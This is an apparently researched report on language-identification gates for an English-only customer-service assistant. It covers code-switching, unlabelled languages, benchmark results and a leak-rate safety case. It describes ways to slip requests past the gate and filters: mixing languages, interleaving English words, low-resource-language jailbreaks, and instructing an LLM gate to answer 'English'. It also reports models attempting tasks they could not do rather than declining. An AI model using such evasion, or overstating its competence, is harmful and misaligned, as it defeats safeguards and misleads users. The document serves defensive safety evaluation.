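People who speak several languages often use two of them in one message or sentence, which linguists call code-switching. For example, *WildChat* (2024), a collection of chatbot conversations, includes a Chinese ChatGPT prompt with one English word, "论文的introduction怎么写" ("How do I write the introduction of a paper?"). In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a small study of code-switching with chatbots, 54 percent of one group of 24 people changed language at least once in a chat about university, and 42 percent did so in a chat about culture. The share is probably much lower among users in general. *MaskLID* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) cites an estimate that about 3.5 percent of tweets are code-switched.

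An identifier that returns one label per text can't show that a message contains two languages. One Turkish post in a test set ends with "güzel bir şarkıya ayrılsın gece falling in love at a coffee shop". The Turkish words mean "let the night be set aside for a beautiful song", and the English words seem to be the song's title. If the label is Turkish, an English-only gate rejects the post, while a Turkish-only gate admits it along with seven words of English. If the label is English, the English-only gate admits a post that is mostly Turkish.

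### Why the two highest scores are not enough

Taking the two languages with the highest softmax scores can miss one of the languages in a mixed sentence. For the post about the song, Kargaran and colleagues report that OpenLID's five highest-scoring labels were Turkish, North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Tosk Albanian, and that English came 15th.

The table gives a simplified example of how this happens, using invented scores for a sentence with six Turkish words and four English ones. Because fastText averages its vectors, a sentence's raw score for a language is the average of its words' raw scores.

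| | Turkish | Azerbaijani | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of each Turkish word | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Raw score of each English word | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average over the ten words | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Softmax score | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Azerbaijani ranks second because it resembles Turkish, although none of the sentence is in Azerbaijani. English ranks last, despite supplying four of the ten words. A threshold low enough to include English would also include Azerbaijani.

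Taking the top two labels also adds a false second language to every text that has only one. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026) tried this with GlotLID in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*. The method found exactly the right pair in 20 percent of mixed sentences and was wrong on every sentence written in one language. An English-only gate that required both labels to be English would reject every input, because the two labels always differ.

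### Ten language pairs

*DIVERS-Bench*, published in September 2025, tested identifiers on informal and mixed-language text. Its single-language part compared eight identifiers on five datasets: professional translations (FLORES), a second set of translations covering less common languages, children's stories, sentences that volunteers read aloud, and tweets (TweetLID). ConLID was designed to cope with unfamiliar kinds of text, but its F1 score fell from 94.1 on FLORES to 59.2 on the tweets. GlotLID's score fell from 93.3 to 71.8.

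Differences in label sets can hide this effect. The older langid.py's score fell from 91.4 on the FLORES languages it covers to 77.4 on the tweets. Across all FLORES languages it scored 30.0, because it has no labels for most of them, so its tweet score looks like an improvement.

*DIVERS-Bench* gives results for five of the identifiers on sentences that mix two languages. It covers ten language pairs, nine of which include English, and counts how often an identifier's two highest-scoring languages were the two in the sentence. The best result was 16 percent, for OpenLID on Basque and Spanish. Of the 50 results, 37 were below 1 percent, and 22 of those were zero. Missing labels may explain some of the zeros. OpenLID, for example, has no label for romanized Hindi, which is common in posts that mix Hindi and English.

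The benchmark also reports a "partial match" score, which is between 44 and 50 percent for every pair. The score is the number of correct labels divided by the number of different labels in the answer and the reference together. If a sentence is in Turkish and English and the identifier returns only Turkish, the score is one half, so an identifier that did this every time would score 50 percent. The reported scores therefore do not mean that the identifiers found one of the two languages in only about half of the sentences.

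Kargaran and colleagues tested GlotLID on 333 posts that mixed Turkish and English. It detected both languages in four posts, exactly one of the two in 323 and neither in six.

A gate's decision on a mixed sentence can depend on which of the two languages the identifier returns. In *DIVERS-Bench*, when one of the languages was English, English was the most frequent label in 27 of the 45 combinations of identifier and language pair. For Tamil-English sentences, it was the most frequent label from all five identifiers. An English-only gate that relied on the top label could therefore admit many sentences that are partly in Tamil.

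### Asking for more than one label

*Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2024) treated the task as tagging each sentence with a set of languages, and compared two ways of doing so. The simpler method used OpenLID's softmax scores and returned every language that scored above 0.3. The other, a new model called MultiLID, scored each language independently, so that a high score for Turkish would not lower the score for English.

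On the mixed sentences alone, MultiLID identified exactly the right set of languages in 2 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the language pair, and OpenLID in 0.6 to 4 percent. MultiLID scores each language independently, which also produced more false labels, including many for rare languages. OpenLID more often returned no label, as it did for 12 percent of the mixed Spanish-English sentences. A gate that admits input that gets no label, as LLM Guard's does, would admit all of those sentences.

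MaskLID, a method by Kargaran and colleagues, identifies one language in a sentence, removes the words in that language, and runs identification again on the remaining words. It needs no new training.

1. The identifier finds the most likely language of the whole sentence, such as Turkish.
2. The program looks up the raw scores of each word and removes the word if Turkish is among its three highest-scoring languages.
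3. If at least 20 bytes of text remain (about 20 unaccented letters), the identifier classifies what is left.
4. The program returns the languages it has found, usually after two rounds.

Step 2 uses the top three languages because some Turkish words score highest as Azerbaijani. If those words stayed in, the next answer might be Azerbaijani. In the simplified example, removing the six Turkish words leaves an average of 6 for English and 0 for the other two languages, which raises the softmax score for English from 0.16 to 0.995. In the real post about the song, the English score rose to 0.9999.

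MaskLID raised the number of Turkish-English posts in which GlotLID found both languages from 4 to 91 out of 333. For Nepali and English, the number rose from 0 to 22 out of 712. GlotLID still found only one of the languages in most mixed sentences, often because the text in the second language was shorter than the 20-byte minimum.

The minimum exists because identifiers are unreliable on single words. One Turkish sentence in the test contains the English word "status". When Kargaran and colleagues gave the identifiers that word alone, OpenLID labelled it Norwegian and GlotLID Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda.

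Looking for a second language also causes false alarms. GlotLID alone labeled 486 of 508 English sentences as English only, but adding MaskLID reduced that number to 459. A gate that admits only messages labeled as English alone would therefore have rejected 9.6 percent of the English sentences instead of 4.3 percent. Setting a minimum of 25 bytes reduced the false alarms, but it also reduced the number of Turkish-English posts in which both languages were found from 91 to 67.

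Radoła and colleagues traced many of MaskLID's errors to the scores for single words. GlotLID gave the correct language an average score of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for isolated words. They trained a new identifier, LiteLID, on both sentences and single words, and replaced MaskLID's rounds with an optimization that assigns all the words at once. It looks for the assignment with the highest total score after subtracting a penalty for each language used, so a second language is added only if it accounts for enough of the text. The table gives the share of sentences for which each method returned exactly the right set of languages.

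| Method | Mixed sentences | Single-language sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID, top label | 0% | 97% |
| GlotLID, top two labels | 20% | 0% |
| GlotLID with MaskLID | 30% | 76% |
| LiteLID with optimization, balanced setting | 54% | 88% |
| LiteLID with optimization, cautious setting | 42% | 96% |

The balanced setting is a large improvement, but it still misclassifies almost half of the mixed sentences. The cautious setting suits a gate whose users mostly write in one language, because it would cause fewer false rejections. Many of the single-language test sentences were clean translations, so both settings may do worse on chat messages.

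### A label for every word

Word-level identifiers label each word instead of the whole sentence. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MixLID*, trained one with 111 language labels. They first trained it on 123 million single-language examples, giving nearly every word the label of its sentence. They then trained it on about 634,000 mixed examples, some of which they made by swapping English words and loanwords.

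On ACS, a collection of mixed-language text that also supplied some of the training data, accuracy per word was 54 percent after the first stage and 93 percent after both. Results on ACS ranged from 83 percent for Danish and English to 98 percent for German and English. On a different test, CodeMixBench, accuracy was 94.5 percent, but that average covers only three pairs: English with German, Spanish and Chinese.

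These scores depend on every word having a correct label, which is not always the case. Kanishcheva, Shvedova and colleagues (2026), in *Study of Language Identification Task on the Token Level for Ukrainian-Russian Code-Switching*, built a dataset from transcripts of the Ukrainian parliament. At first, a single graduate student did the labelling and could consult experts on difficult cases. A review showed the task was harder than expected, and two experts then rechecked much of the work and wrote explicit rules.

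Some words, such as "хочу" ("I want"), are spelled identically in Ukrainian and Russian. When such a word falls between a Ukrainian passage and a Russian one, it could belong to either. The team labelled doubtful cases Ukrainian because most of the transcripts are in that language. Other words are hybrids, such as "огромна" ("huge"), which has a Russian root and a Ukrainian ending.

The best model, a neural network called BERT that uses the surrounding words as context, reached an F1 score of 0.98. GlotLID, which received one word at a time, scored 0.75. Neither score covers the hybrid words, which made up 0.3 percent of the dataset. The team also compared BERT with GPT-3.5 on 2,111 words and examined the 81 on which the two disagreed. For 19 of those words, people could not determine the language either.

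Loanwords cause similar disputes. *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching* (2016) reports that annotators of a Turkish-German collection disagreed about whether "leggings" was English or an established German word. For a gate that accepts only German, the word's origin matters less than whether the German safety tests included words like it.

### Three rules for a gate

Suppose a customer writes to the English-only assistant: "My café order from Casa Lola never arrived, quiero mi dinero ya." The last four words are Spanish for "I want my money now". "Café" is a loanword, and "Casa Lola" is a shop's name. Without the Spanish ending, the gate should admit the message. The table compares three rules on both versions.

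| Rule | Full message | Without the Spanish ending |
|---|---|---|
| Admit if the main language is English | leak | correct admission |
| Admit only if every detected language is English | correct rejection if the identifier detects Spanish, otherwise a leak | false rejection if "café" or "Casa Lola" counts as Spanish |
| Check each span, ignoring spans of one or two words | correct rejection if the word labels are right | correct admission |

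The main-language rule is the easiest to use because it works with any single-label identifier. It handles names and loanwords well, but English filler can let a Spanish request through. The same can happen when a gate pools the text of a whole conversation.

Requiring every detected language to be English is stricter, but it fails when the identifier misses the other language. If the identifier finds both languages in half of the mixed messages and only English in the other half, the gate lets 50 percent of mixed messages through. It would also wrongly reject some English messages, mainly from people who mention foreign names, dishes or places.

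Checking spans lets the developer decide how much of another language to tolerate. LLM Guard's sentence mode does this coarsely and could not separate the two halves of the Casa Lola message. With word-level labels, the gate needs a minimum span length because single-word errors are common. If 5 percent of labels were wrong and errors were independent, a 12-word English message would have a 46 percent chance of containing at least one wrong label (1 − 0.95^12), but about a 0.1 percent chance of containing three in a row. Real errors are more likely than this to occur together, especially in names.

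The span rule still wrongly rejects long names and titles. An English-speaking customer who asks a bookshop for "Cien años de soledad" has written four Spanish words in a row. It also wrongly admits short insertions, so someone could get a Spanish request through by adding an English word after every second Spanish one. A list of permitted names and loanwords would reduce the false rejections, but the developer would have to check that nobody could build a harmful request from the permitted words.

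A single foreign word can greatly affect whether a content filter catches abuse. In *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection*, Chebolu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Detoxify, a filter for toxic English, on Hindi-English text. It caught 98.5 percent of abusive posts with English profanity but only 6.7 percent of those with romanized slurs. An English-only gate with the main-language rule would admit only the posts that it identified as mainly English, but the filter behind it would probably miss the romanized slurs in those posts.

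### Testing the mixture

If the company has tested its safeguards in both English and Spanish, all three rules admit the Casa Lola message, even though the company hasn't tested the two languages together. A filter might detect a threat written in either language but miss it when the verb is in one and the object is in the other.

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) measured how mixing languages changes a filter's decisions. They used English text to train a hate-speech filter and set its thresholds. The filter could allow a text, flag it or send it to a human reviewer. They ran 3,017 test texts through it in English, in a machine-generated mixture of Tamil and English, and in Tamil alone.

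| Result | English | Tamil-English mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent to a reviewer | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Hateful texts wrongly allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% |

Changing the texts from English to a mixture of English and Tamil changed the filter's decision on 26.5 percent of them. The filter let through fewer hateful texts but created much more work for reviewers. It did worse overall on Tamil alone, so its results on the mixture did not match those for either language. The filter had no training in Tamil. One that had passed tests in both languages might handle the mixture better, but the company would have to test it on mixed text to find out.

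The number of such tests grows quickly, from three pairs for three languages to 136 for the 17 entries on AWS's list of tuned languages. A company could instead limit its declared scope to messages in one language at a time. Its gate would then have to reject mixtures of two permitted languages, and even the balanced method of Radoła and colleagues returned the right pair for only 54 percent of mixed sentences.

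## Languages the identifier barely knows or has no label for

Most of the mixed sentences in these tests combined languages that identifiers cover. Louisiana Creole, a critically endangered language with a few thousand speakers, has no label in any of the leading identifiers. People still write it, especially in Facebook and Discord groups devoted to reviving it. Dent and colleagues report that automatic translation often mistakes it for French. When they entered "Mo sòr fé ègzemp-çila pou montré kofè li marsh pa" ("I just made this example to show why it does not work"), Google Translate identified the sentence as Bambara and turned "kofè" ("why") into "coffee". Users can change the label by hand, but only to a language the service supports, such as French or Haitian Creole.

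An English-only gate would correctly reject this sentence under either label, but a French-only gate would reject it if it were labeled Bambara and admit it if it were labeled French. As with Slovak at LLM Guard's gate, the decision depends on which wrong label a text receives, and that can change from one sentence to the next.

### How a common language wins

For each language, an identifier that uses Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the text in that language by the language's prior probability, which is set before the program considers the text and reflects how common the language is. It then picks the language with the highest product. Dent and colleagues illustrate this with English and an invented rare language.

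| | English | Rare language |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.40 | 0.000001 |
| Probability of this text in the language | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.00004 | 0.00000001 |

If a text fits a rare language 100 times better than English, but English was 400,000 times more probable before the text was considered, English still comes out 4,000 times more probable. If these were the only two candidates, English would get a probability of 99.975 percent, so the text would pass even a threshold of 0.99. The rare language comes out as more probable only if the text fits it more than 400,000 times better than English. If each word were twice as common in the rare language as in English, the text would need 19 words to reach that point.

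English is the better guess here for a text picked at random from the web, because about 4,000 such texts are in English for every one in the rare language. That ratio doesn't apply to people trying to get around the English safeguards, because they choose their language deliberately.

Few identifiers apply such a lopsided prior. fastText has no separate prior but learns the balance of languages in its training data, so developers often limit the text in common languages or repeat the text in rare ones. According to Dent and colleagues, texts without obvious clues still tend to be assigned to a dominant language, and the identifier may recognize a rare language by a few superficial features that also occur in noisy text. Rebalancing doesn't help with Louisiana Creole, because a language without a label has a prior of zero, which no evidence can outweigh.

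### A leak that accuracy does not show

In the example from Caswell and colleagues (2020), an identifier searching for a rare language returned ten million false positives and only 9,900 correct results. An English-only gate has the reverse problem, because the identifier may label text in that language as English.

Most summary measures barely register this. Suppose an identifier labels every text in one rare language as English.

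| Measure | Effect of the error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 10 million messages, ten of them in the rare language | falls by 0.0001 percentage points |
| Macro-averaged F1 over 200 labelled languages, including the rare one | falls by about 0.5 points at most from the rare language's own score |
| Macro-averaged F1 over labelled languages, if the rare one has no label | almost no change |
| Leak rate for the rare language | 100% |

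Developers can't count on the assistant to make such leaks harmless by declining messages it doesn't understand. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on stories, conversations, translation and programming in 203 languages. They told the models that refusing was allowed if they couldn't do a task reliably. The models still typically attempted at least 94 percent of the tasks, and wrong output was far more common than refusal.

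These tasks were harmless, so the results don't show how often the models would comply with dangerous requests. But Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier research that found jailbreaks easier to construct and harder to defend against in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. Developers therefore cannot rely on the model to reject harmful requests that the gate lets through.

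### Web text in 109 language varieties

The broadest recent test on ordinary web text is *CommonLID*, from January 2026. More than 80 annotators, mostly language technology researchers working in languages they spoke, marked passages from web pages. The benchmark has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, although some varieties have only a few lines. The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores for eight identifiers, first on the languages each identifier has a label for, then on all 109, counting each language without a label as zero.

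| Identifier | Languages covered | F1 on covered languages | F1 on all 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| Meta's fastText model | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| OpenLID | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| GCLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 34.3 |
| Franc | 70 | 61.3 | 39.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

Six of the eight identifiers score below 70 even on languages they cover. CLD2, a Google program from 2013, scores highest on the languages it covers, possibly because its developers trained it on web pages. GlotLID scores highest on the full set because it has the most labels. Neither column shows a leak rate.

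Some of GlotLID's errors would have made an English-only gate wrongly reject text. GlotLID labelled "Tags: Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F." as Banjar, a language of Borneo, a line naming a piano quartet by Gabriel Fauré as Afrikaans, and two English references as Scots and Manx. An identifier with a short label set that omitted Banjar could not have made the first mistake, so adding labels for languages unrelated to English can also increase false rejections.

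How the team built the benchmark probably makes identifiers look more reliable for an English-only gate than they are. The team used existing identifiers to find pages for the annotators, so text that they could not recognize was less likely to be included. The team also found many stray English lines among the other languages and filtered them out with langid.py, deleting any short line it labelled English and any longer line to which it gave a probability of English above 0.7. This will also have deleted some lines in other languages that langid.py mistook for English, which are the lines most likely to pass through such a gate.

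### Scores on Bible text

For many rare languages, a translation of the Bible is the only sizeable text available. In *ConLID*, Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) trained identifiers on a collection with 2,099 labels, 1,254 of which had only Bible text. An identifier trained on such text learns religious vocabulary and old-fashioned phrasing along with the language, and these raise its score when it is tested on other Bible verses.

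Foroutan and colleagues measured the effect by training an identifier on Bible text alone and testing it on several kinds of text. The table separates languages with at least 10,000 training sentences from those with fewer.

| Test text | F1, at least 10,000 sentences | F1, fewer than 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| Stories and books | 0.852 | 0.764 |
| News and Wikipedia | 0.800 | 0.751 |
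| Web pages, chat logs and machine-translation data | 0.593 | 0.643 |

The rows cover different sets of languages, so part of the drop may come from harder languages. Even so, the kind of text seems to matter more than the amount of training text. Scores are lowest for the category that includes chat logs, and in that category languages with more training text did no better than the others.

*CommonLID* shows the same pattern. GlotLID scored 93.0 on Bible text in 927 languages and 68.6 on the web text. Franc, which was trained on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, scored 95.9 on the declaration and 61.3 on the web text. For many of the rarest languages, researchers have no test text that is separate from the training text. To measure a meaningful leak rate for such a language, a developer would have to ask speakers to write messages in it.

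Foroutan and colleagues tried to make the identifier less dependent on one kind of text by training it with contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of texts in the same language together and pushes those of different languages apart. This raised the average F1 score on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights from 0.738 to 0.770 for 30 languages with little training text. When the only training material was Bible text, F1 on web and chat text rose by about 0.01 or less.

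### Where the errors go

If the identifier mislabeled most rare-language inputs as English, an English-only gate would let many of them through. The error analysis by Foroutan and colleagues doesn't show this. In 2,710 of 3,431 errors on the declaration (79 percent), the identifier chose a "high-resource" label, but they count a language as high-resource if it has at least 10,000 training sentences, and a Bible translation alone is often enough for that. About 79 percent of the labels are high-resource by this definition, so errors spread evenly over all the labels would have given nearly the same result.

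Of those errors, 2,182 were texts in one high-resource language labelled as another. Texts in low-resource languages accounted for 809 errors, of which 528 (65 percent) received a high-resource label. The analysis therefore does not show a general bias towards high-resource languages, let alone towards English.

When the identifier was wrong, it usually chose a related language. For example, it gave texts in Chimborazo Highland Quichua, a language of Ecuador, 15 different wrong labels, but 60 percent of the errors were Southern Pastaza Quechua. An English-only gate would correctly reject a text with either label. The risk of wrongly accepting a text should be greatest for languages whose closest labelled relative is English, such as an English-based creole missing from the label set.

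*CommonLID* had to exempt five languages from its English filter because the filter removed too many genuine lines in them. One was Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its vocabulary from English. The others were Irish, Scottish Gaelic, and two languages of southern Africa, Shona and Southern Sotho, none of which is closely related to English. langid.py has fairly few labels, so missing labels may explain some of these errors, and names and English loanwords may explain others.

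This is the closest these studies come to a direct test of an English-only gate, because the filter also checked whether a line was English. The paper gives no error rates for the five languages, but it shows that an identifier's most frequent mix-ups, which are mainly between related languages, are a poor guide to which languages will get past such a gate.

### Adding languages from a few sentences

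One way to reduce the number of unlabelled languages is to make labels easier to add. Meister and colleagues designed an identifier called UniLID for this purpose. It uses a shared vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and, for each language, a separate table of how often each piece occurs.

1. The program finds every way of dividing the text into pieces from the vocabulary. "Hello", for example, can be "he" + "llo" or "hell" + "o".
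2. For each language, it multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each division and keeps the highest result. If a language's table gives "he" a probability of 0.02 and "llo" 0.002, that division scores 0.00004. If "hell" has 0.001 and "o" 0.01, the other division scores only 0.00001.
3. It returns the language with the highest score, treating all languages as equally likely beforehand.

To add Louisiana Creole to UniLID, a developer would only need to build a table from Creole text, leaving the other tables unchanged. With fastText, the developer would have to retrain the whole classifier. In a test on Wikipedia paragraphs in 235 languages, UniLID also needed much less text.

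| Training texts per language | UniLID accuracy | fastText accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 11% |
| 25 | 89% | 13% |
| 50 | 93% | 68% |
| 100 | 94% | 86% |
| 500 | 96% | 95% |

Every test paragraph was longer than 100 characters and of the same kind as the training text. When Meister and colleagues trained both programs on the Wikipedia paragraphs but tested them on short sentences contributed by volunteers, UniLID's F1 score was 0.42 and fastText's was 0.16. Both programs scored too low to be relied on as a gate for chat messages.

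UniLID also had trouble when languages had very different amounts of training text. On a collection with 1,940 labels, its average F1 score for languages with fewer than 500 training texts was 0.596, compared with 0.750 for fastText. The tables for these languages were so rough that they gave moderate probabilities to text in many other languages. UniLID could therefore label some English messages as an obscure language, and an English-only gate would falsely reject them.

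Meister and colleagues added two corrections that raised the score to 0.781. One makes the penalty for unfamiliar word pieces more uniform across languages. The other applies when the top label belongs to a poorly modelled group and the runner-up's score is close. The program then checks the next four candidates and chooses the highest-ranked one with at least 100,000 training texts, provided its score is close enough.

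The second correction could increase leaks at an English-only gate because it moves doubtful texts to languages with plenty of data. Scots is in one of the groups it reconsiders. The correction may prevent a false rejection when an English message narrowly scores highest as Scots, but it may also relabel a message correctly identified as Scots as English, so that the gate lets it through. On texts that were really in the smallest languages, the corrections lowered the average F1 score from 0.857 to 0.820. The researchers did not report how many texts moved to English.

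Other researchers build identifiers for a single region. *AfroScope* (2026) presents models with 640 labels for African languages and varieties, which outperform earlier identifiers for the continent. A second stage for groups of languages that the models often confuse raises the F1 score on those groups by 1.57 points. A developer could pair a regional identifier with a general one, but this would cause more false rejections, as with OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID.

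### Using the setting as evidence

Dent and colleagues propose adjusting the prior to where a text appears. Louisiana Creole is extremely rare on the web as a whole but common in a group devoted to it. An identifier could use the website, the interface language, earlier messages or a hint from the user to replace the worldwide prior with a local one.

The table applies this idea to their example text, which fits the rare language a hundred times better than it fits English. The local shares are invented, and English is the only other candidate.

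| Share of local messages in the rare language | Probability that the text is English |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 1.0% |

The identifier picks the rare language once it accounts for about 1 percent of local messages, so even a rough estimate of the local share can correct the error. The identifier still needs a model of the language, which a local prior can't supply for Louisiana Creole. A developer can change the priors in a Bayesian identifier without retraining it, and CLD2 accepts hints about the expected language. But fastText and GCLD3 have no simple way to use such information, and Dent and colleagues warn that restricting these two programs to a few languages can make their answers unstable.

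Local priors can also make a gate worse. On an English-language service, a prior based on earlier messages favours English even more strongly than the worldwide prior does, which carries the same risk as pooling a whole conversation. In its simplest form, the proposal removes languages that seem implausible in a given setting. A gate that did this would give text in a removed language one of the remaining labels, possibly English. A developer can avoid this by using context only to raise the priors of other languages, such as Louisiana Creole on a service for Louisiana residents. This would cause some additional false rejections but would not make it easier for other languages to pass as English.

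Dent and colleagues argue that companies also hesitate to recognize a language for commercial reasons, because users may then expect translation, moderation and other services in it. They suggest separating recognition from full support. This suits a gate well, since an English-only assistant can use a label for Louisiana Creole simply to turn away messages in that language.

### Language models as identifiers

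Large language models are trained on text in far more languages than most identifiers have labels for, and they can name a language without choosing from a fixed list. *CommonLID* compared four OpenAI models with GlotLID on about 15,000 texts from its own benchmark and five others. The table gives F1 scores for two of those models.

| Languages tested | GlotLID | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
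| 76 languages that most identifiers cover | 93.5 | 91.8 | 89.0 |
| African languages | 90.6 | 66.6 | 57.3 |
| 1,351 languages | 90.0 | 70.3 | 62.0 |

GPT-5 came close to GlotLID on the 76 widely covered languages but was 24 points behind on African languages. The comparison favours GlotLID because the test included Bible text, the main training material for many of GlotLID's rare languages. The researchers also did not optimize their prompts for the models. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o in every group, most of all on African languages.

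Newer models can name many languages from a small sample. In November 2026, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, gave three models 16 sentences in an unnamed language, each with an English translation. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly named 80 percent of 195 languages, Gemma 4 named 66 percent and Qwen3.6 named 59 percent. Using 256 sentences made almost no difference, which suggests that a model can either recognize a language or it can't. There were 24 languages, including Nuer, Fur and Dyula, that none of the models could reliably identify.

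These percentages are not directly comparable with the F1 scores in *CommonLID* because the languages and the amounts of text differ. Sixteen clean sentences with translations are also far more than a gate gets from a chat message. But the results show clear differences between current models, so a developer would have to test the model used in the gate.

A model's list of the languages it supports can't replace testing. Mukherjee and colleagues used 20 different wordings to ask five models which languages they support, and Llama 4 Maverick listed between one and 183 depending on the wording. The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed and checked the result with GlotLID. Even for languages that passed this check, the models generally answered that they could write the language more often than they correctly identified a sentence in it. Some of the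 apparent failures may be GlotLID's errors, which are more likely in rare languages.

An English-only gate only has to decide whether a message is in English. A model that cannot tell Nuer from related languages may still recognize that a Nuer sentence is not English. This should be easier than naming the language, but langid.py's trouble with Shona and Irish shows that identifiers can fail at it. A language model is also vulnerable to messages that contain an instruction to answer "English". A developer could test such a gate by giving the model short messages in Nuer, Fur and other languages it cannot name, adding English names or instructions to some, and counting how often it answers that they are in English.

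## What the error rates prove: a safety case for an English-only assistant

To use a language gate in the safety case for its customer-service assistant, the company has to argue from the gate's error rates. The simplest argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The safeguards stop harmful requests in English.
2. The gate admits only English.
3. The company's tests in English therefore cover every request that reaches the safeguards.

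Tests of the content filter and the model's refusals support the claim about English. The claim that the gate lets through only English can't be true, because identifiers sometimes mistake other languages for English and no test can rule this out. The company has to replace "only English" with a leak rate, which measures how often other languages get through. How much that rate matters depends on which languages get through and who writes in them.

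### A million messages

All the numbers in this example are invented. The assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, and 3 percent of them are outside its declared scope. For simplicity, "English" here means everything inside that scope, including text that is valid in both English and the writer's own language. The gate has a false rejection rate of 1 percent and a leak rate of 5 percent.

| | Messages | Gate admits | Gate refuses |
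|---|---|---|---|
| English | 970,000 | 960,300 | 9,700 |
| Other languages | 30,000 | 1,500 | 28,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 961,800 | 38,200 |

The 1,500 leaked messages make up 0.16 percent of the messages the gate admits, so the company could truthfully report that 99.84 percent of the messages reaching the assistant are in English, compared with 97 percent without a gate. But the gate also refuses about one English message for every three non-English messages it correctly turns away.

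The 5 percent rate is pooled across languages, so it can hide large differences between them. Suppose 27,000 of the 30,000 non-English messages are in languages with a leak rate of 1 percent. The other 3,000 are in a few languages that the identifier often mistakes for English, with a leak rate of 41 percent. The larger group produces 270 leaks and the smaller one 1,230, which again adds up to 1,500. A tenth of the non-English messages would then account for 82 percent of the leaks.

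### Average harm and determined misuse

Most leaked messages are harmless questions about orders and passwords. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, whatever its language, and the safeguards miss 5 percent of harmful requests in English and 30 percent in other languages.

| | Harmful requests that reach the safeguards | Harmful requests that the safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| English, with the gate | 960.3 | 48.0 |
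| Other languages, with the gate | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| English, without the gate | 970 | 48.5 |
| Other languages, without the gate | 30 | 9.0 |

With the gate in place, leaks add about 0.45 missed cases to the 48 in English. Even if the safeguards failed completely in every other language, leaks would add only 1.5. The company can therefore make a strong claim about average harm without knowing how well its safeguards work outside English. The only measurement of the gate it needs for that claim is the pooled leak rate.

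The same table shows that the gate achieves little on average. It reduces total missed cases from 57.5 to 48.5, so the company refuses more than 1,000 English messages for each missed case it prevents.

These results assume that harmful requests are spread across languages in the same way as other messages, but people determined to misuse the assistant may not follow that pattern. If they all write in the weakest group of languages, the gate admits 41 percent of their requests and the safeguards miss 30 percent of those, so about 12 percent get through, compared with about 5 percent in English. The pooled leak rate does not capture this risk because it reflects what ordinary users write.

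A claim about determined misusers therefore needs the leak rate of the worst language. One reasonable requirement is that no language should give a harmful request a better chance than English does:

leak rate for the language × miss rate in the language ≤ miss rate in English

The table shows the highest leak rate that meets this requirement.

| Miss rate in English | Limit if the safeguards miss 30% in the other language | Limit if nobody has tested the safeguards in that language |
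|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 1% |

The last column assumes that untested safeguards miss everything. This is pessimistic, but a company that has tested only in English has no evidence for a lower miss rate. The limits also become stricter as the English safeguards improve, because a leak then offers a greater advantage over writing in English.

A per-message error rate still doesn't fully measure protection against someone who can try many times. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much effort misuse takes. In its example, a hypothetical developer pays a red team, people authorized to attack the safeguards, and records how long each member needs to get answers to a set of harmful requests. A mathematical model combines these times with experts' estimates of how long misusers would keep trying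 and how much damage they could do. The developer may deploy the assistant only if the expected harm stays below a chosen limit.

Their safety case does not specify which languages it covers. They claim that the test requests are representative of what misusers would ask for, and that red team members are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for. The red team may submit any input, including in other languages, but none of the claims requires this. A developer could meet the stated hiring criterion, technical skill at evading safeguards, with a team that writes only in English. To use this template for an English-only assistant, the company would have to add a claim about the gate's leak rate in each language and have the red team attack the gate along with the other safeguards.

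### How much weaker safeguards are in other languages

The hypothetical safeguards miss six times as many harmful requests outside English as in English. Measured gaps vary widely. *SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested existing filters on unsafe prompts in English and on translations into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Lao and Tagalog. The last column applies the requirement that no language should be easier than English.

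| Filter | Missed in English | Missed in the nine other languages | Highest acceptable leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, larger version | 41% | 50% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 40% | 71% | 57% |

Both filters did worse in the other languages, OpenAI's much worse. But they already missed about 40 percent of the English prompts, so even a language gate that let through many non-English prompts would meet the requirement. A gate is more useful when the English safeguards are good, because people have little reason to switch languages to get around weak ones. The smaller version of Llama Guard 3, for example, caught about 45 percent of the prompts both in English and in the other languages. The figures for the nine languages are averages, so an individual language could need a stricter limit.

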